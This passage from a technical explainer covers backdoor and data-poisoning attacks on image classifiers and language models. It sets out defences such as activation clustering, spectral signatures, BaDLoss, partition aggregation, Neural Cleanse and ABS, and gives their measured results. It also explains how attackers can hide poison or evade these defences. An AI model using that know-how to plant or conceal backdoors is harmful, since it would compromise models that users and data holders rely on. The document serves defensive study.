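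Manoj and Blum measure this spare room with a number they call memorisation capacity. For a given correct classifier and a family of models, such as all linear classifiers, it is the largest *k* for which there are *k* non-overlapping sets of inputs that meet the following condition. For each of the 2ᵏ ways of giving every set one label, the family must contain a model that gives the sets those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. The sets can contain only inputs that ordinary data practically never includes, because the model has to be free to label them either way.

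In the small example the capacity is at least 1. More generally, if a linear classifier takes *d* numbers as input and the ordinary data varies in only *s* dimensions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. An image classifier takes thousands of numbers, and real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

They prove that if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that some permitted trigger can produce, then a trigger exists that works with high probability once the attacker supplies enough poisoned examples. They also prove that if the capacity is zero, no backdoor can meet their definition of success. The number of poisoned examples their proof requires depends on the success rate the attacker wants and the complexity of the family of models, but not on the amount of clean data. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents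 were enough at every model size they tried.

The attacker may not need to see the data. Manoj and Blum prove that, for linear classifiers with far more input dimensions than the data uses, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger with high probability.

The capacity can be zero. In one of their examples, the model must separate two classes with a boundary through the origin, and the ordinary data fills a convex region around the origin. The data then determines every weight, so any rule for triggered inputs would also change the answers to ordinary ones, and the drop in accuracy would reveal the attack.

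The theory covers two-class problems in which some model in the family is exactly right and training finds a model with no errors on the training set. Manoj and Blum do not calculate the capacity of a real neural network, but it is probably large, because earlier experiments showed that neural networks can memorise training sets with random labels.

### Why more testing does not settle it

A user might respond by running more tests. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *q*, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 0.03%. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%.

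This is a good result for ordinary use, but it applies only to inputs like those tested. A backdoor whose trigger appears once in a million inputs adds about 0.0001% to the failure rate, which is well within the limit. The user would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million, and an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs naturally.

The user can't try every possible trigger instead, because there are far too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. A patch of three by three pixels in full colour has 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, possible versions, not counting where it could go in the image.

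Finding the trigger would be easier if similar triggers also activated the backdoor, but they do not do so reliably. When Chen and colleagues used one pair of glasses as the trigger and tested with a different pair, the attack success rate was 0%. In *BackdoorBench*, a backdoor trained with a patch in the top left corner also worked with the patch in the top right corner on one set of photographs, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not hold on a second set, which had 100 classes instead of ten.

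Another idea is to check whether a model's mistakes on clean inputs lean towards the attacker's chosen label. Wang and colleagues found that this consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic sign classifier. They write that a backdoor can affect ordinary errors in unexpected ways, and that the pattern may differ between networks.

These sums rule out only a blind search. A user who has the weights can use them to decide which inputs to try.

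### When a backdoor does cost accuracy

A backdoor can lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) compared eleven pairs of image classifiers. Both networks in a pair had the same design, training settings and random seed. One trained on data in which 10% of the images carried a BadNets patch, while the other saw at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor. The backdoored network was on average 2.06 percentage points less accurate on clean images (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.23).

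That loss is far larger than the differences that Chen and colleagues saw with five images. Some of it may come from losing the clean images that the stamped ones replaced. Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they used more poison, from 97.83% to 95.59% with 1,154 images carrying a very faint cartoon.

A data holder who could train the same model without the poison would notice a two-point gap in accuracy. The user doesn't have the clean training data, so they see only one score and have to guess what it would have been without the backdoor. Training choices unrelated to poisoning change that score just as much. When Xu and colleagues changed only whether the training steps shrink over time, the accuracy of the unpoisoned models fell from 93.71% to 91.09%, a larger drop than the backdoor had caused.

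The size of the accuracy loss is also a poor guide to the amount of poison. In tests of the same type of attack, *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports 93.4% clean accuracy with 5,000 poisoned images and 92.59% with 2,500. The backdoor worked every time in both cases. An attacker who worries about the loss can usually use less poison or a different trigger. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) tested a range of attacks with *BackdoorBench*'s standard settings and found that most succeeded with only limited damage to clean accuracy.

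For language models, the most interesting contrary evidence comes from *ToxScreen*, in which Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean models fine-tuned on the same data minus the poisoned examples. They used three standard benchmarks of reasoning and common sense, plus TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark that tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. The backdoored models stayed within about 2.5% of the clean ones on average across the four benchmarks, but the gap reached 10% on TruthfulQA.

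Backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests lowered its TruthfulQA score, while those that made it speak negatively, either in general or about one person, raised it. Scores on the other three benchmarks did not split this way, so random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use ordinary benchmark scores to spot tampering.

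But measuring any of these gaps requires a matched clean model, which the user in *ToxScreen* does not have. Without one, the user can't tell whether a TruthfulQA score is normal for that model or ten points off. A user who has the base model can measure how far the score has moved since fine-tuning, but honest fine-tuning can move it too. Some backdoors raise the score and others lower it, so the user wouldn't know which direction should cause concern.

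## Which training-data defences do catch backdoors, and why can the user not run them?

RONI, TRIM and the outlier filters miss a backdoor because they check for lost accuracy or for inputs with unusual raw values. A backdoor does change the network's activations on the poisoned examples, and usually how quickly the network learns them, so a data holder can do much better by measuring these.

### Looking at activations instead of pixels

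The dataset in the last section contains 500 stamped photographs labelled "aeroplane". A network trained on it classifies both a real aeroplane and a stamped cat as "aeroplane", but it uses different features for each. It responds to wings and sky in the real aeroplane, and to the patch and features of cats in the stamped cat. The activations in the later layers should therefore differ, even though the output is the same.

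Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through it again and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort these records by class and compress each one to ten numbers.
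4. Split each class into two groups with *k*-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each record to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because *k*-means returns two groups even when there is no poison. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect group and have it classify that group. The new network will label most real aeroplanes correctly, but it will label stamped cats as cats because it never learned to link the patch to the aeroplane label. The score is the number of examples that the new network gives their training label, divided by the number it gives the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison. In the tests, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.54.

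With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% when it was run on raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse".

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two groups. For each class, the data holder does the following:

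1. Record the activations *R*(*x*ᵢ) of a late layer for every example, and subtract their average, *R̂*.
2. Find the direction *v*, a vector of length 1, along which the results vary most. This is the top singular direction.
3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)².
4. Remove the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

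The data holder then retrains the network from scratch on what remains. In an invented class of ten examples with two activations each, the average is (0, 2) and the activations vary most in the vertical direction, so *v* = (0, 1).

| Examples | Activations | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 4 |
| Two clean | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 4 |
| Two clean | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
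| Two clean | (0, −1) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| Two stamped | (0, 10) | (0, 8) | 64 |

A data holder who expects at most two poisoned examples removes three. Both stamped examples go, along with one clean one.

Tran and colleagues prove when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, below one half. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If

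‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off on the projection misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. The reason is that mixing two groups with different averages adds variance along the line between them, equal to ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖². If the gap is wide enough, this extra variance outweighs the ordinary variation within each group, so the top direction must point roughly along that line.

The condition is harder to meet when there is less poison. At 10% poison, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart, and at 1%, at least 24.5σ. The constant 6 is not the best possible, so the method may work with smaller gaps.

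Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In 20 of 36 runs, one round of removal eliminated every poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place. After retraining, the network gave the attacker's label to triggered images at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data.

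Spectral signatures, the method Tran and colleagues developed, uses mathematics from robust statistics, the field that also supplies defences against accuracy-lowering attacks. Tran and colleagues tried several of those existing defences, none of which reliably found the poisoned images. Their own method also failed on raw pixels but worked better when they applied it to activations. Koh and colleagues evaded the SVD filter by concentrating their poison in a main direction of variation, which is the pattern spectral signatures is designed to detect.

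The separation is not always so clean. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a 2021 paper discussed below, compared both methods on six attacks. They did well on two, including the BadNets patch, and poorly on the other four, most of which spread a faint or varying pattern over the whole image. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), says that activations separate badly when the trigger is subtle, such as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph, although Tran and colleagues' triggers included single pixels. Attackers can also design their poison to reduce the separation.

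*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral-signature defence to models trained on source code, where attacks succeeded every time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Watching how quickly the network learns each example

TRIM discards the examples with the highest loss after training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, instead suspect the examples with the lowest loss early in training. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks. Average loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

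Simply removing low-loss examples does not work well, because many clean images soon have low losses too. Li and colleagues therefore change the training in two stages:

1. For the first 20 passes, minimise sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ for each example, where ℓ is its loss and γ is 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. Once an example's loss drops below that, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned ones falls too fast for the push to hold it. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
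2. Train on all the data for a further 60 passes to recover accuracy. Then, for the last 20, lower the loss on the remaining examples while raising it on the suspects, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

With a BadNets patch, adding the threshold raised the share of set-aside images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%, but this still identified only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. Deleting those 500 and retraining from scratch left the backdoor working every time, whereas using them for unlearning cut the attack success rate to 3.04%. A data holder who finds only some of the poisoned images can therefore still largely remove the backdoor by unlearning them.

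Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, though the hardest attack to remove still succeeded 29.81% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs averaged 84.76%, slightly higher than without the defence but below the 89.12% reached by a network trained only on clean data.

The method depends on the network learning poisoned data faster than clean data, which does not always happen. *BackdoorBench*, as described earlier, reports a case where the network learned a BadNets patch more slowly. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports some attacks that are learned faster than clean data and others that are learned more slowly. In one attack, the loss on poisoned images was higher than on clean ones for the first ten passes through the training data and lower afterwards.

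The BaDLoss defence looks for examples whose loss changes in an unusual way during training. The data holder needs 250 examples known to be clean, trains the network for 30% of the normal time, and records every example's loss after each pass through the data. BaDLoss treats each example's list of losses as a point in space, and scores the example by the average logarithm of its distance to the 50 nearest known-clean examples. The data holder then removes the 40% of the dataset with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

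Suppose the trusted examples have losses of about 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three passes. An image with losses of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 is at a distance of 2.0 from the trusted examples, and one with losses of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.9 is at a distance of 1.6. An ordinary image with losses of 1.9, 1.3 and 0.7 is at a distance of 0.2. BaDLoss would flag the first two images, while a search for low losses would find only the first, which the model learns quickly.

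Alex and colleagues also note that web data may contain poison from several attackers at once. They planted seven backdoors in one CIFAR-10 network and six in a classifier of German road signs. This lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The table gives each network's attack success rate, averaged over all its backdoors.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Road signs: clean accuracy | Road signs: attack success |
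|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.76% | 81.12% | 97.09% | 89.24% |
| Activation clustering | 91.83% | 83.23% | 97.82% | 88.84% |
| Spectral signatures | 90.82% | 46.36% | 96.56% | 80.79% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, modified | 90.73% | 63.87% | 97.13% | 86.20% |
| BaDLoss | 88.43% | 7.98% | 94.75% | 10.29% |

Activation clustering splits each class in two, so it has trouble when several attackers target the same class. But it did little better against single attacks on CIFAR-10, where the average success rate was still 66%. The comparison also puts anti-backdoor learning at a disadvantage. Alex and colleagues found its unlearning stage unstable, so they removed the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained instead, although Li and colleagues had found the unlearning stage essential.

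BaDLoss discards many clean images. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least four fifths of those it removed were clean. Rare classes lose the most. On the road signs, it rejected 52.5% of clean images from the smallest classes and 25.5% from the largest. Its results also vary. In a separate test of how much data to remove, the same CIFAR-10 settings gave an average attack success rate of 11.35%. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate from 88.57% to 15.61%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.99% to 54.49%.

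An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could adjust the trigger or the poisoning rate until the network learns the poisoned examples at a normal pace. Alex and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train many networks to find the right settings, but they did not test it.

### Training many networks and letting them vote

Another approach limits the effect of the poison without trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* separate parts, trains one network on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by *k*. An attacker who adds one poisoned example therefore affects only one part, one network and at most one vote.

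Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph of a cat, and 31 say "cat", 12 say "dog" and 7 say "aeroplane". Each poisoned example can at best turn one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog". After nine such changes, the count is 22 to 21 and "cat" still wins. After ten, it is 21 to 22. The answer is therefore safe against any nine added examples, whatever they contain. In general, if the winning class *c* has *n*_c votes, the number of added or removed examples it can withstand is

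ρ = ⌊(*n*_c − max over *c*′ ≠ *c* of (*n*_c′ + 1[*c*′ < *c*])) / 2⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term 1[*c*′ < *c*] equals 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because the earlier class wins a tie. Replacing an example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

This guarantee applies to each input separately, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate limits only a model's average loss. If the photograph of the cat has a patch in the corner, the networks vote on the photograph with the patch, and the same arithmetic holds. The data holder can compute ρ from the votes without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

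The guarantee is that the model gives the same answer it would have given if trained on clean data, but that answer may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore states that the protection extends to backdoors only if the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data.

The method's main weakness is that it tolerates little poison. The table shows how many examples can be added to or removed from the training data while at least half of the test images still get the correct answer.

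| Dataset | Training images | Networks | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

On CIFAR-10, nine images are 0.018% of the training set, and the 500 stamped photographs in our example far exceed that. Each of the 50 parts would contain about ten of them, so every network might learn the patch and vote for "aeroplane". The formula would then give ρ = 25, which is correct but doesn't help, because the attacker added 500 images.

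With more networks, the attacker has to change more votes, but each network learns from fewer examples and becomes less accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 networks to 250 lowered both accuracy and the amount of poison the defence could withstand. A variant by Levine and Feizi withstands hundreds of changes on the same dataset, but only if the attacker can change labels and not images, and so cannot stamp a trigger on them.

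*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee somewhat by using each example to train several networks instead of one. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting over separate parts already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

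### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Suppose 500 of the real aeroplane photographs come from an agency that prints its logo in the corner. A network could learn that the logo means "aeroplane", and would then classify a photograph of a cat with the same logo as an aeroplane. Nobody attacked this dataset, but it could contain the same pattern as if someone had.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) prove that without some information about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, so no method can detect backdoors in general. Every detector that works must therefore assume something about how backdoors differ from natural features, and they show that existing defences often leave this assumption unstated.

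Clean models provide some evidence for the objection. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for triggers in models that nobody had poisoned, and found patterns that worked like backdoors. The researchers then added images with these patterns to sets of clean images, and ran activation clustering on these mixed sets and on entirely clean ones. The two groups' scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

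Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define this formally and derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees, which worked well in their experiments. The assumption is plausible, because an attacker wants a few examples to have a large and reliable effect. But Alex and colleagues count it among the assumptions that their loss measurements contradict, since networks learn some backdoors more slowly than ordinary features. A dataset with seven backdoors is also a problem for the assumption, because they can't all be the strongest feature.

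Partition aggregation avoids the problem of determining whether a feature is natural, because it assumes only that the attacker controls very few examples.

### What the data holder has and the user lacks

| Method | What it assumes about the poison | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | It forms a separate group of activations | The training set |
| Spectral signatures | It shifts activations strongly in one direction | The training set and an upper estimate of the amount of poison |
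| Anti-backdoor learning | The network learns it faster than clean data | The training set and control of training |
| BaDLoss | The network learns it at an unusual pace | The training set, control of training and 250 trusted examples |
| Partition aggregation | There is very little of it | The training set and control of training |
| Khaddaj and colleagues' method | It carries the strongest feature in the data | The training set |

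The user of a finished model has neither the training set nor control of the training. They might have the 250 trusted examples, but nothing else in the right-hand column, and BaDLoss uses those examples only as a standard for judging the rest of the data.

A user who has the weights can compute activations, but activation clustering works by separating poisoned examples from clean ones, and the user has no poisoned examples. If they run it on a clean set, it will split the real aeroplanes into two groups of real aeroplanes, however many images they use. The user can't run methods that track learning either, because the finished weights contain no record of how the loss on each example changed during training. Voting methods need several networks, and the user has only one.

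Asking the supplier to run these checks helps only if the supplier is honest, because a malicious one could remove the poison from the training set before running them.

A user may still be able to run the unlearning stage of anti-backdoor learning, because the triggered examples it needs don't have to come from the original training set. With only a backdoored network and 500 clean images, Li and colleagues used the method of Wang and colleagues to reconstruct a trigger from the network. They stamped it on the clean images and trained the network to unlearn its response. The attack success rate of a BadNets patch fell from 100% to 0.12%, and clean accuracy barely changed. A user can do the same only if they can first recover a trigger they have never seen.

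## Can the user reconstruct the trigger of an image classifier?

A user who has the weights can search for the trigger with a program that calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. The program can start with a random pattern and use these calculations to improve it step by step until it activates the backdoor. Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse on this idea in 2019, for a user who has only the finished model and a clean set.

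### The shortcut into one label

To make a clean classifier label every photograph as an aeroplane, someone would have to change a large part of each photograph, because cats and ships look little like aeroplanes. If the classifier has a backdoor and the attacker chose "aeroplane" as its target label, adding a patch to the corner of a photograph from any other class is enough.

Let δ(*t*) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model give label *t* to images of all other classes. If *t* is the attacker's label and the trigger has size |*T*|, then δ(*t*) is at most |*T*|, because the trigger itself is such a change. For the other labels, δ should be much larger. The user doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so Neural Cleanse estimates δ for every label and looks for an unusually small value.

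It describes a possible trigger with a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. The pattern gives every pixel a colour, and the mask gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The stamped image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. The search for label *t* then solves

min over *m*, Δ of Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ · Σ *m*,

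where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the pixels. The first term is low when the model *f* gives the stamped images the label *t*. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full procedure is:

1. Pick a label *t* and start with an arbitrary mask and pattern.
2. Stamp them on the clean images, run the images through the model, and compute the total above.
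3. Adjust the mask and pattern to reduce the total, leaving the model's weights alone. Adjust λ along the way so that more than 99% of the stamped images still get the label *t*.
4. When the total stops falling, record the size of the mask, Σ *m*.
5. Repeat for every label, then test whether any of the masks is unusually small.

### Testing for an outlier

The last step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical value lies from the median. The table applies it to ten invented mask sizes for a classifier with a 3×3-pixel trigger and the target label "aeroplane".

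| Label | Mask size | Distance from the median (96) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 8 | 88 | 5.40 |
| Deer | 78 | 18 | 1.10 |
| Bird | 85 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Frog | 90 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Ship | 94 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Cat | 98 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Horse | 103 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Dog | 107 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Car | 112 | 16 | 0.98 |
| Lorry | 120 | 24 | 1.47 |

The median of the ten distances, the MAD, is 11. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which would estimate the standard deviation if the mask sizes followed a normal distribution. Each label's anomaly index is its distance from the median mask size divided by 16.3. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so only "aeroplane" counts as infected.

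An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the tiny aeroplane mask would inflate it, and "aeroplane" would score only 2.7. But the MAD also fails if enough labels are infected. If the attacker had planted a backdoor for each of the first five labels, with masks of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median would fall to 55, the MAD would rise to 46.5, and the index for "aeroplane" would be 0.68.

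### What Neural Cleanse achieved in 2019

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method and took two from an earlier attack whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2.

| Model | Labels | Size of the real trigger | Size of the reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
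| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger aimed at neurons | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger aimed at neurons | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the real one. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. Every reconstructed trigger still worked on more than 97.5% of images. The search therefore finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the attacker's trigger. Finding such a pattern is enough to detect the backdoor, but its differences from the real trigger can matter for repair.

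The set of clean images can be small. The main tests used the training images, but the method still separated infected from clean models with half of the test images, which was only 325 images for the public figures. Time is a bigger problem when there are many labels. The full search took 5.2 hours on the YouTube model, although dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

The evidence on false alarms was limited. In the YouTube model, the test flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one. It flagged no clean models, but there were only five, because the last two models in the table came from the same clean network. A detector that wrongly flags 40% of clean models would still flag none of the five about 8% of the time.

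Wang and colleagues also looked for backdoors that their method would miss:

- **Large triggers.** A larger trigger needs a larger mask, which stands out less. On road signs, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image on the digits and 39% on the YouTube faces, where honest labels need larger masks.
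- **Many infected labels.** On road signs, the outlier test became unreliable beyond 8 infected labels out of 43, and on the digits beyond 3 out of 10. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a person who looked at the reconstructed patterns could have spotted them.
- **Several triggers for one label.** With nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same road sign, one run found only one of them. The researchers had to detect and repair three times before all nine stopped working.
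- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** If a trigger turns cats into aeroplanes but leaves ships alone, no small mask works on every class. The remedy is to search every pair of source and target labels. This worked in one test on the digits, but it multiplies the cost by the number of labels.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The search can also find the wrong pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a yellow rectangle and whose target was "aeroplane". Depending on the random starting point, the search found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%. A wing is a real feature of aeroplanes, and its mask need not be unusually small.

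Their own method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), looks inside the network first. It assumes that the backdoor works through a neuron that pushes one label up whatever the image shows:

1. Run a clean image through the network and record the activations.
2. Vary one neuron's activation over a wide range, keep the other neurons in its layer at their recorded values, and see how the score of every label changes.
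3. Repeat with images of other classes. For each label, keep the smallest rise seen on any image, because a trigger should work on all of them.
4. Rank the neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the next one, and keep the top ten.
5. For each of these, search for a small mask and pattern that excite the neuron and disturb the rest of its layer as little as possible.
6. Stamp the pattern on clean images that the search did not use, and measure how often it produces the label.

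In one illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image, and the score for "car" is 0.1. Raising the activation to 70 lifts the score to 1.2 and changes the classifier's answer to "car". An ordinary neuron's activation is harder to raise this far by changing only the image, because the same pixels also affect neighbouring neurons.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one image per label. In most of the backdoored models, the reconstructed trigger worked on at least 90% of images. On CIFAR-10 with pixel triggers, Neural Cleanse detected between 7% and 27% of backdoors with one image per label, and between 60% and 73% with the whole training set. The comparison favours ABS because most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image, and on one CIFAR-10 network Neural Cleanse found every trigger covering up to 4% but none covering more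 than 6%. Its figures for Neural Cleanse are also detection rates, while those for ABS measure how well the reconstructed triggers worked.

ABS relies on narrower assumptions about how a backdoor works: each label has one trigger, the trigger works on every class, and a single neuron is enough to reveal it. Liu and colleagues tried to break the last assumption by training backdoors that spread their effect over many neurons. ABS still found them, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

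### Triggers that are not small patches

A mask penalty makes sense only if the trigger covers few pixels. Many later attacks change the whole image slightly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* lists attacks that blend in a faint cartoon, add a reflection like one from a window, warp the image slightly, or apply an Instagram filter. In others, the pattern and its position depend on the image, so there is no fixed patch to recover. The mask for such a trigger would have to cover most of the image, so its size would not distinguish the attacker's label from the others.

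Researchers responded by changing what the program searches for. ABS could already reconstruct simple filters by searching for a transformation of the image instead of a patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes two further methods. FeatureRE looks for a common pattern in the activations of stamped images as well as in their pixels, and it classified 93% of models correctly. UNICORN searches for a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the image at the same time. Its reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of images across eight attacks. These methods cover more kinds of trigger, but a wider search also gives the program more ways to make a clean model misclassify images.

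### Backdoors that nobody planted

Researchers call a trigger-like pattern in a clean model a natural backdoor. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, one pattern reconstructed from a clean CIFAR-10 model looked like antlers and made the model classify most images as deer. Most deer in the training photographs have antlers, so the model had learned to rely on them. The highest success rate of a reconstructed trigger was 80% in clean CIFAR-10 models, not far below the lowest rate in backdoored ones, 90%.

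Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), explain why planted backdoors look like those that arise in ordinary training. Suppose an input consists of three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*), and the trigger sets *z* to 5. Every input with the trigger then lies on the plane *z* = 5. If the model classifies every point on that plane as "dog", setting *z* to 5 turns any input into a dog. They prove that a backdoor that always works, and responds to no other trigger, corresponds to exactly one such flat region, called a hyperplane when there are more dimensions. Ordinary training can also produce these regions, because networks use activation functions made of straight pieces. Their remedy changes the training process, so a user who has only the trained model cannot apply it.

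A small mask is weak evidence of tampering, because backdoors are also common in normally trained models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. In one standard ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image changed the answer to the same wrong label on 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%.

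Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by comparing a reconstructed trigger with the real differences between classes. If a pattern turns horses into deer by activating the neurons that respond to antlers, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%. But an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a natural feature, and Ex-Ray would then be less likely to flag it.

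Finding a natural backdoor doesn't show that the supplier did anything wrong, so it is a false alarm if the user only wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model. It is still a weakness, because anyone else with the weights can run the same search and use the pattern.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

TrojAI provides the best evidence of how well these methods worked by the early 2020s, because its organisers tested them on models that the competing teams had not seen. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best trigger reconstruction method scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in four image classification rounds in 2020 and early 2021, and 0.86 in a fifth round in September 2022. Another team's reconstruction method scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three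 of these rounds, which shows that the details of the search matter a great deal.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition. However, some of the teams trained their final detector on many models already labelled as clean or backdoored, which a user with one downloaded model does not have. One team's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of these models.

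A class can look suspicious because of its own strong features or because of a planted trigger. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) try to remove the interference from natural features. They use clean examples to identify each class's own features, then penalise the trigger search for using them.

An invented example with three numbers per input shows the effect. Clean deer inputs vary only in the first number, clean aeroplane inputs vary only in the second, and the trigger is the third. The model's weights are (6, 0, 0) for "deer" and (0, 4, 3) for "aeroplane". For each label, the detector searches for the input of length 1 with the highest score.

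| Label | Highest score, any direction | Highest score without the class's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 6 | 0 |
| Aeroplane (attacker's label) | 5 | 3 |

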